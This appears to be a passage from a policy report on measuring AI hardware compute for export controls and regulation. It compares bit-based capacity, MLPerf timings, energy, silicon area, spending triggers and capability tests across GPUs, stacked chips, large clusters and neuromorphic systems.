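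That result depends on the inputs, so it can't serve as a chip specification. Hawkins and Vuduc instead define *compute-channel capacity* as the most information an operation could carry across all possible mixes of inputs. The small multiplier has seven possible products, so its capacity is log₂ 7, about 2.8 bits. Multiplying capacity by operations per second gives a rate. The rates of independent units add up, so halving the clock speed and doubling the number of units leaves the total unchanged.

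Exact capacities are hard to calculate for real chips, so the proposal includes an approximation:

maximum information per operation ≈ the smaller of (total input bits, total output bits)

The approximation gives 16 bits for an 8-bit multiplication with a 16-bit result. The US export formula also gives 16 for each 8-bit multiply-accumulate, so an H100's TPP of 15,800 is roughly its capacity in trillions of bits per second. The approximation can be too high, as with the small multiplier, where it gives 4 bits instead of 2.8.

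The proposal improves on TPP mainly in how it treats noise and zeros. If an analogue chip gets each bit of its output wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, each bit carries only 0.71 bits of information, so a 16-bit result counts as about 11 bits. Zeros in known positions carry no information, so skipping them adds nothing to a chip's measured performance.

The proposal could also settle part of the argument about spiking chips, because a number from 0 to 255 carries at most 8 bits whether the chip sends it as up to 255 spikes or as eight binary digits. The paper limits its definitions to exact digital computing, but in an online discussion Hawkins said the approach could extend to noisy, analogue and neuromorphic hardware.

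### What a rule based on bits would need

Regulators would first have to decide what counts as one operation. Suppose a chip multiplies 1,000 pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds up the results. The score is 16,000 bits if each multiplication counts as an operation, but at most 26 bits if the whole calculation counts as one, because the total can't exceed about 65 million. An analogue chip that produces the sum in one step could therefore score about 600 times lower than a digital chip that gets the same answer in 1,000 steps. Defining an operation as one multiply-accumulate would solve this, but would bring back much of the old difficulty with counting operations.

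A measurement can count either a chip's capacity or the work it actually does. Capacity suits an export rule because it depends only on the hardware, while actual work depends on the data. Hawkins gives the example of a program that uses 64-bit arithmetic on numbers that would fit in 4 bits, and thinks it should not get 16 times the credit for doing so. A meter of actual work would have to record the distribution of values flowing through the chip. Ordinary operation counters don't record this, and a developer might regard it as confidential. For noisy chips, a laboratory would also have to agree on an error rate, which may vary with temperature and age.

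Even if officials solve these problems, bits are a poor unit for a training threshold. Under the bit-length approximation, switching a training run from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers halves its score. If the model learns equally well, the developer could do twice as much training under the same limit.

### A separate model for each architecture

In *The Case for Fine-Grained Tracking of Compute for AI*, Shafiq and Biewer (2026) say they think it is a mistake to search for one general measure. They point out that well-optimised AI workloads use 35 to 50% of a chip's peak rate, while others use as little as 10 to 20%. An owner who raised utilisation from 40% to 60% would get 50% more computing from the same chips, but a limit based on peak rates would not capture the increase. Nvidia's Rubin CPX platform gets some of this gain by running prefill and decoding on different sets of GPUs.

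Shafiq and Biewer also argue that the standard units no longer mean the same thing on different chips. FuriosaAI builds its accelerator around tensor contractions, which are more general than matrix multiplication. They say each of the accelerator's operations does more computation per unit of data than a GPU's, so the two peak rates aren't comparable.

Their alternative is a scaling model for each type of architecture. Analysts would keep a profile of each chip's design, manufacture and deployment. The profile would identify the current bottleneck, track work on removing it, and estimate what would happen if that work succeeded. The bottleneck for GPUs is largely utilisation, while for Groq's chips it is the cost and density of on-die memory and the number of chips needed to hold a large model. Forecasters would then project each type separately instead of extending one trend line for all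 of them.

Separate models would probably give better forecasts, but they would be much more complicated to use. TPP is a one-line calculation that an exporter can do from a datasheet. With separate models, officials would have to decide which profile applies to a chip like the DF1000, which combines an older processor with bonded memory, and the chip's maker would argue for the most lenient one. Two chips that perform equally well could end up with different legal duties.

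The profiles would also need constant updating. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, has said that moving the company's library of standard circuits to a new manufacturing process used to take eight people about ten months, and that an AI tool now does it overnight. If new designs appear that much faster, so will new bottlenecks. Hawkins, who wants the kind of general measure that the article rejects, asked the team behind it who would use the results and warned that covering everything in depth would exhaust the team's resources. The team has not yet published a detailed method. For now, the profiles look more useful for helping officials decide when to revise a formula than for replacing one.

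### Timing a standard task

A regulator can avoid defining an operation by giving every system the same job and timing it. The industry group MLCommons already runs such a test, MLPerf Training, which measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. NVIDIA (2026) reports that in the November 2026 round, 1,024 of its new Vera Rubin chips finished the DeepSeek-V3 test in 4.14 minutes, compared with 8.03 minutes for the same number of its older GB300s. Google entered both NVIDIA GPUs and its own AI chips (TPUs) in the same round (Google, 2026), so the method works for at least two architectures.

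A time means little without the size of the system. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Supplemental Discussion* (2026) includes results from the cloud company CoreWeave for the same test on GB300s:

| Chips | Minutes | Chip-minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 5.54 | 11,300 |
| 4,096 | 3.09 | 12,700 |
| 8,192 | 2.02 | 16,500 |

The largest cluster used 46% more chip time than the smallest for the same job, though CoreWeave calls this near-linear scaling. A timed test includes such losses, so it measures Huawei's large systems more fairly than the sum of their chips' peak rates does.

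The measured speed difference between chips also depends on the task. Across seven tests, NVIDIA's new chips were between 1.4 and 2 times as fast as its old ones, even though both are GPUs. That range is much wider than the normal variation between runs, which is very roughly 5% for most tests according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*.

Neuromorphic chips are harder to include in benchmark comparisons. MLPerf's stricter division requires every entrant to train the same model, which might be a very poor fit for a spiking chip. A looser division allows other models, but then the systems no longer do the same task. NeuroBench has tests better suited to these chips, but its tasks are far from frontier training.

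Companies enter MLPerf to show that their chips are fast, but under an export limit based on benchmark scores, they would want to score low. A maker could submit poor software, get a low score and release better software after the sale. An official laboratory would therefore have to tune the test itself, which takes time and skill for an unfamiliar chip.

### Energy for the same task

The same test can measure energy. *MLPerf Power* (2024) gives a standard method for systems that draw from microwatts to megawatts. The method measures performance per unit of power, because power draw alone doesn't show how much work a system did. MLCommons also warns against measuring only the AI components.

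Few companies have submitted energy results for training. The June 2025 round had 20 participants, according to MLCommons (2025), and only Lenovo reported power. IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* gives Lenovo's result as 6.11 gigajoules for adapting a language model on two GPUs. At 2 kilowatts per GPU, about the average in Nvidia's GB200 rack, using that much energy would take almost 18 days. The original figure may have been in megajoules, in which case the run would have taken about 25 minutes.

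Chip specifications cannot replace measurements of energy use. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* warns that peak operations per watt do not predict the energy a chip uses to serve a real model, because moving data takes most of it. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPUs with chips from Cerebras, SambaNova, Groq and others. Some of the alternatives drew 10 to 60% more power than GPUs when idle, so their energy per answer depends heavily on how busy they are.

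### Counting silicon and memory

Officials can measure the area of silicon before anyone knows how fast the chips will run. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. The dies for 20,000 H100s would cover about 230 wafers, ignoring defects and wasted edges. Reaching the same peak 8-bit rate with Huawei's Ascend 950s would take about 450 wafers.

Wafer area gives a useful upper limit on the computing power a factory can produce, but only for a known process and clock speed. Transistor counts account for density but not for slower clocks, and they include transistors that only store data.

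Some physical checks assume a particular kind of chip. CSET's *A Growing Yard* describes a rule that required factories to treat HBM and more than 50 billion transistors as warning signs. It notes that the HBM sign works poorly for ordinary processors, which rarely use HBM. The HBM sign also works poorly for AI chips that keep all their memory on the die.

Memory capacity doesn't change with clock speed, and it limits the size of the model a system can hold. But comparing systems by memory gives different results from comparing them by arithmetic rate. CloudMatrix 384 has 3.6 times as much high-bandwidth memory as Nvidia's GB200 rack but only 1.7 times the peak arithmetic rate. Storing a 405-billion-parameter model takes at least 11 H100s with 16-bit numbers, six with 8-bit and three with 4-bit, so a fixed memory limit would allow larger models as number formats shrank.

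### Money and the developer behind it

Spending is comparable across very different chips, because buyers usually won't pay the same price for much less performance. An H100 does about 40% as much arithmetic as a chip in Nvidia's GB200 rack. But IFP, a US think tank, estimates that the H100's generation, Hopper, provides about 70% as much training per dollar as the newer Blackwell generation. A limit on spending would therefore allow more similar amounts of training on the two generations than a limit on the number of chips would.

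Prices can mislead in other ways. A company that designs its own chips pays closer to the cost of making them, buyers of smuggled chips pay extra, and a government may subsidise domestic hardware. An auditor can correct for some of this if a company shares its financial records, but otherwise has little information to work with.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes using spending to choose which developers to regulate, instead of choosing which models to regulate. Its sample law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development for general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. A covered company's duties would extend to all its risky activities, including how it protects algorithmic secrets and checks its staff for saboteurs.

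Their case against compute triggers rests partly on OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model that could outperform many frontier models at coding, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. They also list questions that any definition of training compute has to answer, such as whether to count work that a developer repeats after a crash. Another is whether all of a model's running time counts as training if it keeps learning while people use it, which applies directly to brain-inspired hardware.

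A limit based on a company's budget avoids those questions, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to need updating less often than a limit based on models. They compare AI companies to banks, whose products can become risky overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the firm. Drug regulators, by contrast, can focus on individual products because a drug doesn't change after it leaves the factory.

An entity trigger could miss a small team that copies a frontier model's methods on cheap, efficient chips, because the team could stay far below the $1 billion threshold. Its hardware might even be the reason it stays below, so chip design can still affect whether the trigger applies.

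### Testing the model

Capability tests hold up best across hardware types, since a model that can break into computer networks is dangerous whatever it was trained on. Under the June 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), US officials now measure models' cyber abilities with classified benchmarks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

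Outsiders can't check how the White House framework for testing AI models works. Officials finalised it in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reports that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will review the model. She suggests keeping the detailed tests secret but publishing a simple measure of compute or capability as a first screen, as export rules do with chip performance. That would restore some predictability, although nobody can be certain what a model can do until it exists.

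Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings new legal duties. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring the tests, but would then need another criterion for deciding which developers must run them.

### Four designs side by side

The next table applies these measurements to one example of each kind of hardware. M marks a measurement of a working system. S marks a specification, an outside estimate, or a calculation from them. J marks a judgement, and a dash marks a missing figure.

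| Measurement | GPU: Nvidia H100 | Stacked, older process: DF1000 | Many weak chips: CloudMatrix 384 | Neuromorphic: Hala Point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP (roughly trillions of bits per second) | 15,800 (S) | 8,320 (S) | 4.8 million (S) | No settled way to score it (J) |
| Operations to train a given model | Standard formula works (J) | Standard formula works (J) | Standard formula works (J) | Can vary 40-fold with the counting rule (S) |
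| Standard training task | 8.03 minutes on 1,024 newer GB300s (M) | – | – | Would probably need a different model (J) |
| Logic area | 814 mm² (S) | More than 730 mm² (J) | 510,000 mm² (S) | – |
| Memory | 80 GB (S) | – | 49.2 TB (S) | 128 billion synapses (S) |
| Energy | 1.3 pJ per 16-bit operation at peak (S) | – | 1.9 pJ per 16-bit operation at peak (S) | 405 mJ per token on 24 of its chips' type (M) |
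| Spending as a guide to computing power | Good (J) | Unclear, no sales record yet (J) | Fair, but scarcity distorts prices (J) | Poor, mostly research systems (J) |
| Tested capability | Depends on the model (J) | Depends on the model (J) | Depends on the model (J) | Could change if the system keeps learning (J) |

Only two entries in the table are measurements, and they describe different tasks. The DF1000 has the most gaps among the three conventional designs because its maker hasn't published the figures. An independent test of one chip would fill several of these gaps. Even complete specifications would not make Hala Point, the neuromorphic system, directly comparable to the others.

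### Measurements that fail in different ways

Two imperfect measurements can work well together if different things upset them. Energy and silicon area are a good example, because slower clocks save energy by using more silicon. Take the earlier cluster of 20,000 half-speed chips, which did the work of 10,000 H100s on about 4.5 megawatts. An inspector who used ordinary H100s as a guide would get these estimates:

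| Basis of the estimate | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Power | 6,400 |
| Silicon area | 20,000 |
| True value | 10,000 |

**One estimate is too high and the other too low, so the true figure lies between them.** The gap between them also suggests that the chips run slowly. An inspector with only one estimate would have no reason to suspect anything.

The energy and area estimates would both be too low if a better manufacturing process reduced the energy and chip area needed for each operation. If it halved both, both estimates would be 5,000 H100-equivalents, half the true number. The inspector would then need to identify the process or time a standard task on a sample chip.

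Measures of arithmetic and memory bandwidth complement each other, because a limit on arithmetic alone would underrate how useful a chip like the DF1000 is for generating text. Capability tests can account for the effects of better algorithms or unusual hardware, which a count of training operations can miss.

How a rule combines two measurements matters as much as which ones it uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a rule can apply when either of two conditions is met or only when both are. Suppose two measurements each miss 20% of the systems a regulator cares about, and their errors are unrelated. A rule that applies when either limit is exceeded misses 4% of those systems, while one that requires both misses 36%. Under New York's original law, models in the main category had to exceed both an operation count and a spending limit.

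An either-or rule also catches more harmless systems, so it is better suited to light duties such as reporting than to bans. Errors in different measurements are often related. Peak rate, TPP and H100-equivalents are all based on the same datasheet, so combining them would add almost no protection against a chip whose maker understates its speed.
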